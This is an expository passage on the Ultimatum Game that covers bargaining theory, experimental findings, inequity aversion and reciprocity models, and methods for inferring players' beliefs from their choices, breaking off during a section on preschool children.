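# Inferring Beliefs from Choices in the Ultimatum Game, and Testing Artificial Agents on It

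## The Ultimatum Game and the beliefs it involves

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, called the pie, and the responder accepts or rejects the suggestion. If she accepts, each player receives the suggested share, and if she rejects, neither receives anything. Economists first ran the game around 1980 to test bargaining theory. Psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have since taken it up, partly because each player's choice depends on what they think about the other. The proposer has to guess what the responder will accept, and the responder may wonder why he made his offer. Researchers study how people infer a player's thoughts from a choice, when that inference is sound, and whether artificial agents can make it too.

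### Rules and equilibrium

In a game with a pie of 10 coins, the proposer offers the responder from 0 to 10 coins and keeps the rest if she accepts. In the standard version, the two are strangers who play once, and both know the rules and the size of the pie.

If each player cares only about their own money, game theorists solve the game backwards, starting from the last move. The responder accepts any offer of 1 or more, because some money is better than none. At an offer of 0, accepting and refusing are the same to her. A proposer who foresees this gains nothing by offering more than 1, so he offers 1 and keeps 9. He might offer 0 if he trusted her to accept it. The two players' plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach.

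The Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard, which requires only that neither player could gain by changing plans while the other's plan stays fixed. Güth and Kocher (2013) note in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any division of the pie can be a Nash equilibrium. If the responder plans to refuse everything below 5 and the proposer expects this, he does best to offer 5, and she loses nothing by the threat because she never has to carry it out. Backward reasoning rules out this equilibrium, since a responder who wants only money would accept 2 coins once they were on the table.

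The argument for the smallest offer therefore assumes both that the proposer is greedy and that he believes the responder is greedy. His acceptance belief is the probability he assigns to a given offer being accepted. He can multiply it by what he would keep to find how much he expects to earn from that offer. If he thinks an offer of 2 has a one in five chance of being accepted, he expects 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 coins from it. If he thinks an offer of 4 has a nine in ten chance, he expects 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 coins, so even an entirely selfish proposer with these beliefs would offer 4 rather than 2.

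### What people do

At a workshop in 1977, Werner Güth obtained 1,000 German marks for experiments, and he spent part of it on this game. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the results in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. The pies ranged from 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split, and the average offer was 37% of the pie. When the players played again a week later, the average fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014) quotes the experimenters' conclusion that players "do not hesitate to punish if their opponent asks for 'too much'".

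Later experiments supported this. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the pie and responders refused 16.2% of offers. With pies measured relative to local incomes, the share offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest and the largest, but responders refused less often when more was at stake. Mean offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 51% in one Japanese sample. The averages weight some groups heavily, since 28 of the 75 results came from the United States and nearly two-thirds came mainly from students of economics or business.

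The overall refusal rate is low because few proposers make low offers. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept 40 to 50% of the pie, and that acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, puts the point where most responders refuse at 20% or less. Some experimenters measure each responder's threshold directly by asking for her minimum acceptable offer before she learns the proposer's offer.

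Given how responders behave, offers of around 40 or 50% also earn proposers the most money, so a generous proposer and a prudent one would make much the same offer. The dictator game can help separate these motives because the recipient cannot refuse. Dictators give away 28.3% on average, according to an earlier meta-analysis cited in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023). That is about 12 points below the average ultimatum offer, which suggests that fear of refusal accounts for part of the usual offer, though the comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

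### Explaining a refusal

If a proposer offers 2 coins out of 10 and the responder refuses, both get nothing. An onlooker could explain this single refusal in at least five ways.

| Explanation | What the responder wants | What she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of a small share | Not to end up far behind the proposer | That accepting would leave her with 2 and him with 8 |
| Anger at an intended slight | To pay the proposer back | That he could have offered more and chose to treat her badly |
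| Suspicion of hidden money | Not to let a cheat profit | That the real pie is larger than 10 |
| Hope of better offers later | More money in the long run | That refusing now will bring higher offers in future |
| Misunderstanding | As much money as possible | Something untrue about the rules, for instance that she may haggle after refusing |

A player's wants are how she would like things to turn out, her beliefs are what she takes to be true, and her intentions are what she means to bring about by acting. Intentions draw on both wants and beliefs. The money-seeking player of the theory accepts the offer, while the confused responder in the last row wants exactly the same thing but refuses, only because her belief is different.

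In the first explanation, the responder's choice doesn't depend on who made the offer or why, so she needs no beliefs about the proposer's mind. Economists model this explanation as inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the version that Cochard and Flage use, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a responder who receives less than the proposer values the outcome at her own payoff minus α times the gap between their payoffs, where α measures how much she minds being behind. Accepting 2 coins out of 10 is worth 2 − 6α to her and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses whenever α is above one-third. Her minimum acceptable offer is 10α / (1 + 2α), which rises towards 5 as α grows.

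Yet people do seem to care how an offer came about. Eric van Damme observes, in his part of van Damme and colleagues, that responders are more likely to accept 1 coin out of 10 when chance produced the split or the rules left the proposer no choice. Believing that an offer came from chance can have a similar effect. The Machiguenga accepted almost any offer, and in interviews they attributed both their role in the game and the amount they received to a kind of lottery.

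Responders may refuse low offers out of habit, with no thought of the future, even though hoping for better offers makes little sense in a game that strangers play once. In everyday bargaining, a reputation for refusing bad deals can be useful, and habits learned there may fade slowly. Ken Binmore, Alvin Roth and Larry Samuelson, also writing in van Damme and colleagues, describe a computer simulation with a pie of $40 in which proposers began by offering about $33. Offers took some 6,000 rounds of trial and error to change significantly, while a responder in a laboratory plays perhaps ten rounds.

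Confusion surely explains some refusals, but Güth and Kocher argue that it cannot explain the general pattern. If players make more mistakes when a mistake costs them little, mistakes might explain why they refuse tiny offers more often than large ones, but not why so many responders refuse substantial sums. This argument is about responders as a group, so it does not show whether this particular responder misread the instructions. Her refusal alone does not show this either, since all five explanations lead to a refusal.

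### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is a belief about what the other player will do or is like, such as the proposer's belief that the responder will refuse 2 coins, or the responder's belief that the proposer is greedy. A second-order belief is a belief about what the other player believes, and it can change how the responder interprets an offer. If she thinks the proposer expected her to accept 2 coins, she will think he meant her to have them, but if she thinks he expected her to refuse, she will think he meant her to have nothing. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger build both kinds of belief into a formal account of kindness, which they summarise in van Damme and colleagues.

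Psychologists often number orders of belief one lower than game theorists do. Gross's article *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism* gives "I think Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" as an example of first-order belief. Game theorists would call it second-order because it is a belief about a belief, and the following sections use their numbering.

This draws on mentalizing, or theory of mind, which is the general ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to other people and use them to explain or predict what they do. *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, a paper on how people play competitive games against humans and machines, describes it as "cold cognition" about a partner's mind, in contrast to sharing the partner's feelings or movements.

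The classic test of mentalizing is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who answers "in the cupboard" has distinguished Maxi's belief from what she herself knows. If the chocolate had stayed in the cupboard, she could have answered correctly just by saying where it was, without considering Maxi's belief. Wimmer and Perner tested each child on two such stories. According to their abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3-to-4-year-olds answered both correctly, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since only about a fifth of the 4-to-6-year-olds who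 answered wrongly had forgotten where the object started. Children who understood the false belief could usually also work out where the character would send a rival he wanted to deceive.

The same separation matters in the Ultimatum Game. An onlooker may know that the pie is 10 coins and that the proposer hid nothing. To explain the refusal by suspicion, she has to attribute to the responder a belief she knows is false.

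How confident should she be in that explanation? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of two things: how likely the explanation was beforehand, and how well it predicts the refusal compared with the alternatives. Suppose that one responder in ten suspects hidden money, that suspicious responders refuse an offer of 2 nine times in ten, and that all others refuse it six times in ten. After a refusal, the probability that this responder was suspicious is

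(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14.

The refusal has raised it from 10% to only 14%, because most people who suspect nothing would have refused as well.

### Watching and playing

An onlooker and a player may reason about the same person's mind, but the onlooker only has to predict correctly. In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, Palfrey and Wang (2009) put people in the onlooker's role by showing them the early rounds of a previous experiment and paying them for forecasts of the later choices. In *Belief formation*, Hyndman, Özbay and colleagues (2012) asked outside observers to predict a player's actions in a repeated game and found that average accuracy was quite poor. The best and worst observers started from similar beliefs but revised them differently as the game went on.

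A player has money at stake and feelings about the offer, and her own moves affect what she can learn. A proposer who always offers 5 never finds out whether the responder would have accepted 3. Some psychologists go further and hold that people understand others in a fundamentally different way when they interact with them. *On the relationship of online and offline social cognition* describes this position, which is called the second-person approach. *An Active-Inference Approach to Second-Person Neuroscience*, a 2023 review, gives some evidence for a difference. For instance, people look less at a stranger sitting across from them than at the same stranger on a screen, and exchanging glances with someone who can respond produces more widespread brain activity than passively viewing the same images. These findings concern gaze, and it is uncertain how far they apply to anonymous bargaining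 over money.

Tests of mentalizing divide in the same way. In an observer test, someone states what the players in a game believe or will do. In a player test, the person or machine plays the game, and the tester judges their mentalizing by their moves. The two tests can give different results, because a proposer who offers half out of habit will do well without thinking about the responder, and a responder who understands exactly why she was offered 2 coins may still refuse them.

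## What an offer or a rejection can reveal

A proposer with 10 coins who cares only about money picks the offer x that maximizes (10 − x) × p(x), where p(x) is his acceptance belief for that offer. Suppose he is sure that the responder will accept 5, gives an offer of 4 an 80% chance and gives an offer of 3 a 50% chance. He expects 5 × 1 = 5 coins from offering 5, 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 from offering 4 and 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 from offering 3, so he offers 5. A proposer who thinks equal shares are right would also offer 5. If the first proposer gave an offer of 4 a 90% chance instead, he would expect 5.4 coins from it and would offer 4, although he still cares only about money.

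An onlooker who sees an offer of 5 therefore can't tell whether it came from a fair-minded proposer or a cautious one. If she knew that he wanted only money and was sure an offer of 5 would be accepted, she could infer that he gives an offer of 4 at most a 5/6 chance of acceptance, an offer of 3 at most 5/7 and an offer of 2 at most 5/8. If she knew his beliefs instead, she could infer something about his wants. Several combinations of wants and beliefs fit the same choice equally well, which economists call an identification problem.

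### Manski's six proposers

The economist Charles Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, raised this problem for games in which one player proposes and another responds. He set out an example again in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). Every proposer in it has one of two wants and one of three beliefs. Some want only their own money. The others care equally about both players' money, which Manski writes as the two payoffs multiplied together. With a pie of 10 coins, the six types make these offers:

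| The proposer believes that the chance of acceptance | Wants only his own money | Cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| rises from 50% at an offer of 0 to 100% at 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| rises from 0% at an offer of 0 to 100% at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| rises from 0% at an offer of 0 to 100% at 10 | 5 | 6.7 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. In the middle row, both kinds of proposer make the same offer, so an onlooker could not tell them apart even by knowing their belief. The offers of 2.5 and 6.7 do identify the proposer's type, but only because the onlooker knows that no other types exist. If the list of possible types were longer, those offers would be ambiguous too.

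Researchers often get around the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that proposers know how often responders really accept each offer. They can then use the proposers' preferences to explain whatever the true acceptance rates don't. Manski finds this assumption implausible, because a proposer would have to solve the same inference problem as the economist, usually with less data. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* adds that the researcher is assuming the players already know what the experiment is meant to discover. Without the assumption, experiments can still put limits on how common each type is, though they can't in general give exact shares.

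A high offer can reflect generosity or an expectation that a lower offer would be rejected. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which 60% of farmers offered at least 40% of the pie, compared with 11% of students. The farmers may have been more generous, but a selfish farmer who knew his neighbours might also have offered 40%, because 89% of farmers accepted that offer and they were much less likely to accept anything lower.

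### What a rejection implies

A responder has seen the offer before she decides, so she doesn't have to predict anyone's next move. This makes a rejection easier to interpret than an offer, as long as she cares only about how much each player ends up with. The formula for inequity aversion given earlier covered a player who falls behind. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, also allow for a player who dislikes being ahead:

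U = own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

Here U is how much the player values the outcome, α is the same as before, and β is how much she minds having more than the other player. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A player with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a coin and giving it to a poorer partner. With a β of 1, she is willing to throw a coin away just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

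A responder's refusal of 2 coins out of 10 implies that her α is above one-third, but it doesn't show how high her minimum acceptable offer is. She might have refused 3 or 4 as well. If she accepts 3 on another occasion, her α is at most three-quarters and her minimum lies between 2 and 3.

Even this inference depends on what she believes. If she thinks the pie is 20 coins, accepting 2 would leave her 16 coins behind the proposer, and she would refuse with any α above one-eighth. An observer unaware of her suspicion could greatly overestimate how much she minds inequality. Fehr and Schmidt also left the proposer's intentions out of the formula to keep it simple, although they accept that intentions matter.

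The formula shows how a proposer's wants can affect his offer in the same way as his beliefs. The proposer who thought an offer of 4 had a 90% chance of being accepted made that offer when he cared only about money. With a β of 0.3, he would value having 6 coins to the responder's 4 at 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 5.4. The offer's expected value would be 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86, so he would prefer the even split, which is worth 5 to him. With a β above 0.5, he would offer 5 whatever his beliefs about acceptance were, provided he didn't think smaller offers were safer, so his offer would reveal nothing about those beliefs.

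### Removing the chance of refusal

Researchers can use the dictator game, in which the receiver can't refuse, to study offers that don't depend on the proposer's beliefs about acceptance. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both the dictator and ultimatum games with students. According to Fehr and Schmidt, none of the 67 paid ultimatum offers, from pies of $5 and $10, was below 20% of the pie, and 82% were between 40 and 50%. The dictators gave less. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that 79% of those dictators with $10 gave something, but only 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

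Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone can't explain ultimatum offers. Since many dictators still gave money away, selfishness combined with fear of refusal can't explain everything either. Different people played the two games, so the comparison works for groups but doesn't reveal which of the proposers who offered half would have given half as dictators. Researchers now make the same comparison with language models.

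It also assumes that people want the same things in both games, but dictators' gifts depend on small details of the experiment. Bolton and colleagues describe an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and others in which the experimenter could not find out what any particular dictator had given. Two-thirds gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half. Hoffman's group thought that dictators usually give partly because someone is watching. Bolton and colleagues tested this and found no effect of being watched. They attribute the differences between experiments to context, including the written instructions. Forsythe's instructions told players that the money had been "provisionally allocated" to each pair, which might suggest that the receiver had some claim to it.

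*Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* challenges the usual interpretation more directly. It attributes the gap between ultimatum and dictator game offers to dictators restraining a generous impulse, rather than to proposers working out what responders will accept. If that is right, the gap overstates how much beliefs about acceptance affect offers, because removing the responder's power to refuse also changes how proposers act on their own preferences.

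### Asking proposers what they believe

Manski recommends asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities and using the answers alongside their choices. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) did this in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, with members of a Dutch internet panel that represents the general population. They randomly assigned 377 people to be ultimatum proposers, 335 to be responders and 260 to be dictators. The pie was 1,000 points, worth 10 euros. Proposers chose among eight offers, which excluded an equal split so that everyone had to offer either more or less than half.

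After choosing an offer, proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight offers. Some instead estimated how many would reject each one. The researchers asked afterwards so that the questions could not influence the choice, and they did not pay for accurate estimates.

Responders said whether they would accept each possible offer before learning which one they had received. This approach, called the strategy method, reveals how each responder would answer offers that proposers almost never make.

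| Points offered | Ultimatum proposers who offered this | Dictators who gave this | Responders who would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| 150 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 15.5% |
| 300 | 4.2% | 10.8% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 39.3% | 51.1% | 93.2% |
| 550 | 53.1% | 25.0% | 91.6% |
| 700 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 68.3% |
| 850 | 0% | 0.8% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 54.9% |

A money-seeker who knew these acceptance rates would offer 450, expecting to earn about 513 points, compared with 412 from an offer of 550. Yet more than half of the proposers offered 550. They might have wanted the responder to do well, or doubted that she would accept 450. Proposers' answers showed that they were much too pessimistic about acceptance. The baseline estimates in the researchers' model put the believed chance of acceptance at about 54% for 450 points and 59% for 550. But a money-seeker with those beliefs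 would still offer 450, expecting 299 points rather than 265. Pessimism of this kind doesn't explain the larger offer, so many of these proposers probably disliked getting more than the responder.

Bellemare and colleagues then estimated wants and beliefs together. In their model, a proposer weights the value he places on each split by how likely he thinks it is to be accepted, and his choice includes some random error. They compared this model, which used proposers' stated beliefs, with a version that assumed rational expectations, meaning that proposers' beliefs were correct. They tested both on the dictators, whose choices neither model had been fitted to. The version with rational expectations predicted that 67% of dictators would give nothing and that almost none would give 450 points. The version with stated beliefs predicted 7% and 44%. The actual figures were 7% and 51%. Assuming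 rational expectations would therefore have made the Dutch public look far more selfish than it was.

The fitted model also suggests that different kinds of people can make similar offers for different reasons. It predicts that highly educated, non-working men under 35 mostly make near-equal offers because they think lower offers are too risky. Non-working men over 54 with little education are predicted to make much the same offers, but because they dislike inequality.

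Knowing a responder's answer to every offer narrows the possibilities but can still leave a wide range. The most common pattern, which 89 responders followed, was to refuse 300 points or less and accept 450 or more. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this means an α between 0.75 and 4.5, so these responders might mind being behind moderately or intensely. Telling which would require smaller steps between the offers.

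Another 43% of responders refused very high offers as well as very low ones. Nearly a third turned down 700 points, which would leave the proposer with 300. Fehr and Schmidt's formula could explain this only if β were above 1.75, well outside the range they allow. Strong social norms may be one reason. Another, which Bellemare and colleagues take from earlier experiments, may be that people think they are unlikely to receive such an offer. A responder loses no money by refusing an offer that will never come, so answers about it may reveal little about what she would do with the money in front of her. Experimenters disagree about how much this matters more generally. One comparison found no difference between the strategy method and immediate responses in the Ultimatum Game, while another found a difference in a version with only two possible offers.

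### Offering a sure sum instead

Researchers can also infer a belief from a choice when they control the other factors that affect it. Molnár and Heintz (2015), in *Beliefs about people's prosociality*, measured how generous receivers expected dictators to be. In one part of their experiment, the dictator chose either to keep 600 units and give the receiver 300, or to keep 500 and give her 700. Without knowing his choice, the receiver could either accept it or take a sure sum instead. She made this decision for 20 different sums between 300 and 680.

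Suppose she takes the sure sum whenever it is 400 or more, and otherwise relies on the dictator. At about 400 she is indifferent between the two. If S is this switching point and u(S) is how much she values that sum, her believed chance that the dictator chose the generous option is

p = (u(S) − u(300)) / (u(700) − u(300)).

If she values each extra unit equally, this gives 100 / 400 = 25%. But if she dislikes risk, she might take the sure sum even if she has more faith in the dictator than that. If the value she places on money rises with its square root, for example, the same switching point implies a belief of about 29%. Molnár and Heintz therefore had every participant choose among several bets beforehand, and used those choices to correct for attitudes to risk.

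They also designed the decision to exclude other motives. The dictator received his own share whatever the receiver did, so she could not reward or punish him by taking the sure sum. He also didn't know that she had this option. In a pilot with 20 people who did know, dictators chose the selfish option in the vast majority of cases. If the dictator had known, the receiver would have had to guess how he would respond to her alternative rather than how generous he was.

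The 117 participants made fewer than one inconsistent choice per set of 20 on average, so they were probably acting on a fairly stable belief. Their beliefs also changed sensibly with what the dictator stood to gain or lose, but were too pessimistic in three of the four sets. When dictators could either keep 700 and give 200 or give both players 600, participants expected 64% of dictators to take the selfish option, but only 22% did.

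This method can give wrong results for people with betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of losing out through another person's deliberate choice. Such a receiver would take a low sure sum even if she trusted most dictators, so the formula would make her beliefs look more pessimistic than they are. Molnár and Heintz doubt that this explains their results, because participants who stated their beliefs directly were even more pessimistic than their choices implied. If betrayal aversion had distorted the choices, the direct statements should have been more optimistic.

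### Can players report their own beliefs?

Molnár and Heintz found only moderate correlations, from 0.34 to 0.45, between the beliefs people stated and those inferred from their choices. They suggest that stated beliefs may partly be after-the-fact rationalisations. The questions also differed. Each choice concerned a single dictator, while the direct question asked about 100 people, and people tend to judge an individual more kindly than a population. If that explains the gap, both measures could be right, but a researcher has to ask about the same thing that the player is deciding on.

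The wording of a question about beliefs can change the answers. In the Dutch experiment, proposers who estimated how many people would accept an offer gave lower acceptance rates than those who estimated how many would reject it. In the fitted model, the difference is about 22 percentage points for an offer of 300 and 6 for an offer of 450. Bellemare and colleagues correct for it by assuming that the two wordings shift answers equally far in opposite directions, so that the true belief lies halfway between. They need this assumption to recover beliefs from the answers, but they can't test it using those answers alone.

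Paying for accuracy seems to make less difference. Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, asked proposers about their beliefs with and without rewards for accuracy. The answers fitted a sensible view of how responders behave for 75% of proposers with rewards and 81% without. Rewards can also distort the answers, because a player paid for correct predictions may state a belief that insures her against a bad result in the game.

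Other evidence on whether people act on their stated beliefs is mixed. Some experiments have found that players often fail to choose the best action given those beliefs, but Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter found that stated beliefs explained players' choices better than beliefs that an analyst inferred from earlier moves. The Dutch dictators provide a more demanding test. In that test, flawed stated beliefs still accounted for people's wants much better than the assumption that everyone's beliefs were correct.

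Wants and beliefs also tend to be correlated, so a researcher can't treat them as independent. In Molnár and Heintz's experiment, participants who had chosen selfishly as dictators expected more selfishness from others. *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Biased Beliefs and Distributional Other-Regarding Preferences* likewise finds a strong relationship between people's own social preferences and those they attribute to others. The Dutch proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance were less bothered by having less than the other player. A researcher who ignored this correlation might attribute an offer to a proposer's optimism when it really came from his wants.

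Castillo and colleagues also show how much a researcher can learn from choices without assuming that beliefs are correct. Their 83 participants played many ultimatum games in which the size of the pie and the cost of giving varied. The researchers assumed that a player welcomes any change that leaves nobody with less and increases her own payoff by at least as much as anyone else's, and that proposers expect responders to feel the same way. If so, a proposer's choices should be consistent across the games. For example, if he picks split A when B is available, he should not later pick B when he could have chosen A and had money left over. The choices of 69 proposers passed this test, and nine of the other 14 failed by a tiny amount.

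A proposer who passes the test behaves as though he had stable wants and reasonable beliefs, but many different combinations of wants and beliefs could produce the same choices. The test also depends on the assumption about responders, which fits some populations better than others. A responder who refuses 700 points out of 1,000 violates it, since accepting would give her 700 more and the proposer 300 more. Nearly a third of the Dutch responders refused such an offer when asked about it, and many Dutch proposers correctly expected acceptance to fall once offers exceeded half.

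## How responders read the intention behind an offer

In an 8–2 split, the proposer keeps 8 points and the responder gets 2. A responder who cares only about how much each player ends up with should give the same answer whatever else the proposer could have offered. Researchers can test this by keeping the split fixed and changing the proposer's other options. If the responder's answer changes, she is reacting to more than the two amounts, perhaps to what she thinks the proposer meant by the offer.

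### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, ran this test with the mini-ultimatum game, a reduced version in which the proposer chooses between only two splits. One split was always 8–2. The other was 5–5 in one game, 2–8 in another and 10–0 in a third. In a fourth game, the proposer had no alternative to 8–2. Responders knew the proposer's options and said which splits they would accept before learning which one the proposer had chosen.

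Knowt's *The Ultimatum Game*, a set of student notes, reports that 44% of responders refused the 8–2 split when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, and 27% refused it when the alternative was 2–8. *Fairness overrides reputation* (Güney and Newell, 2013) reports that 9% refused it when the alternative was 10–0, although the notes put this figure at 2%. Responders also refused less often when the proposer had no alternative than when the proposer could have offered 5–5.

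What an 8–2 offer reveals about the proposer depends on what else he could have offered. If he could have chosen 5–5, he took three extra points at the responder's expense. He probably didn't think 8–2 was less likely to be refused, so fear of refusal can hardly explain his choice, and she has good reason to call him greedy. If his alternative was 2–8, he has an excuse, because that split would have left him as far behind as she is now. If it was 10–0, he chose the more generous split. Only 31% of proposers chose 8–2 over 5–5, but 73% chose it over 2–8.

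Inequity aversion alone can't produce these results, because the formula given earlier leaves out the split the proposer didn't choose. Someone with an α above one-third would refuse 8–2 in all four games, and someone with a lower α would always accept it, so the refusal rate would be the same in each game. Random mistakes wouldn't explain the differences either, because they should be about equally common in each game. Dislike of inequality may still play some part. The working-paper version, *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, favours models that include both the players' intentions and their preferences about who gets what.

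### When nobody chose the offer

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount told some responders that the other player had divided the money, others that a neutral third party had, and others that a roulette wheel had. A third party chooses deliberately but gains nothing from the split, so the responder can't attribute a low offer to greed. Schug, Takagishi and colleagues (2016), in *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, report that Blount's responders were significantly more likely to refuse an unfair offer if they thought it was intentional.

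Güney and Newell combined this approach with the mini-ultimatum game. In their first experiment, they repeated the four games with 50 psychology students in Sydney. The students thought other participants were making the offers, but a computer made them, choosing 8–2 as often as Falk's proposers had. In the second experiment, 45 other students learned that a coin flip would decide between the two splits. In the third, 96 responders played four rounds with real proposers, two with each partner, and their decisions became public before they changed partners.

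| Alternative to 8–2 | Refused when the proposer chose | Refused when a coin chose | Refused in repeated, public play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 60% | 37% | 52% |
| 2–8 | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| 10–0 | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| None | 14% | 22% | 49% |

When the alternative was 5–5, 60% of responders refused the offer if the proposer chose it, and 37% refused if a coin did. This difference is the clearest evidence that responders were punishing a decision. The figures make intentions and outcomes look about equally important, although Güney and Newell conclude that intentions matter more. Refusal rates in the 5–5 and 10–0 games differed by 42 percentage points when the proposer chose and still by 22 points when a coin chose. Many students apparently minded missing out on an equal split even when nobody had denied it to them. The samples were also small. When there was no alternative, the coin had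 nothing to decide, so the two experiments posed the same choice. Yet 14% refused in one and 22% in the other, which gives some idea of how much two such groups can differ by chance.

The third experiment tested whether people refuse low offers in one-off games because they act, out of habit, as though they had a reputation to protect. If so, giving them a real reputation should have made them refuse more often when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, but refusals rose significantly only when the proposer had no alternative. Those refusals were concentrated in the first round with each new partner, at 74% and 62%, compared with 42% and 17% in the second round with the same partner. These responders may have been warning new partners not to make such offers later, so even a refusal that can't be a response to bad intentions may reflect a belief about the other player.

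### Adding intentions to the payoff

Economists have tried to write this reaction to intentions as part of a player's payoff. Matthew Rabin proposed the first such model in 1993, and Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, describe it along with two later ones. In Rabin's approach, a player judges an action by comparing what it gives her with what she might have received. Her reference point is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs that the other player could have given her. Anything above it is kind and anything below it is unkind. The responder's payoff is then

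U = own money + Y × (kindness of the proposer) × (kindness of her response)

where Y is how much she cares about repaying kindness or unkindness. If both kindness terms are negative, their product is positive, so she gains something by hurting a person who was unkind to her.

The proposer's kindness depends on what he expected to happen, so the responder's payoff depends on her belief about his expectation (a second-order belief) as well as on money. Rabin's model covers games without a sequence of moves. In 2004, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended it to games in which players take turns and revise their beliefs. In the mini-ultimatum game, the responder can assume that the proposer expected her to accept, because he has no reason to pick a split that he expects her to refuse.

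Suppose he offers 8–2 when he could have offered 5–5. She could have received 2 or 5, so her reference point is 3.5 and the offer falls 1.5 short of it. Refusing would cost him 8 points. It is therefore worth Y × (−1.5) × (−8) = 12Y to her, while accepting is worth 2, and she refuses if Y is above one-sixth. Changing the alternative changes the reference point:

| Alternative to 8–2 | Her reference point | Kindness of offering her 2 | She refuses if |
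|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | Y is above 1/6 |
| 2–8 | 5 | −3 | Y is above 1/12 |
| 10–0 | 1 | +1 | Never |
| None | 2 | 0 | Never |

Unlike inequity aversion, this model can explain why people refuse 8–2 more often when the alternative is 5–5 than when it is 10–0. But it also predicts the most refusals when the alternative is 2–8, because the responder could have received 8. Both the original experiment and the Sydney one found more refusals when the alternative was 5–5. The model also cannot explain why a minority refuse when the proposer has no choice.

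Falk and Fischbacher's 2006 model avoids both problems. It measures unkindness by the gap between the two players' shares, 6 points here, and multiplies this by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the proposer passed up a split that would have given the responder more without leaving the proposer with less than the responder. If the better split would have left the proposer with less, the factor is lower, but never below a minimum that represents how much the individual responder dislikes unintended inequality.

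When the alternative is 5–5, the factor is 1, and the model correctly predicts the most refusals. In the other three games the factor is at its minimum, so the model predicts the same refusal rate in each. But the Sydney students refused much more often when the alternative was 2–8 than when it was 10–0 or there was none, which suggests that they only partly accepted the proposer's excuse.

Hinz and Nicklisch tested both approaches online with almost 500 people and twelve mini-ultimatum games. The distance from the midpoint predicted refusals poorly. The intention factor worked well when the proposer had two options but not when he had four. One reason may be that it compares splits in pairs, so a single kind alternative makes every less generous option count as fully unkind. Hinz and Nicklisch suggest judging intentions against all the available options and using the gap between the players'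 shares to measure how unkind the offer is.

Few experiments measure the beliefs that these models depend on. Hinz and Nicklisch describe one by Dhaene and Bouckaert (2010), who asked players for their first- and second-order beliefs in a mini-ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma. Given the beliefs the players reported, their choices were very consistent with Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, especially those of second movers.

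### Children who fail the false-belief task

If refusing a low offer always depended on such beliefs, children too young to reason about beliefs should rarely refuse one. Two Japanese studies of preschoolers allow a rough check. *The Role of Cognitive and Emotional Perspective Taking in Economic Decision Making* (Takagishi, Koizumi and colleagues, 2014) tested 146 children aged 3 to 6. Each child played face to face with a classmate, and each pair had ten stickers to divide. The proposer placed the stickers on a divided tray. The responder could accept by lifting the tray, which sent each child their share, or refuse by pushing a lever that dropped all the stickers into a box for the experimenter to keep.

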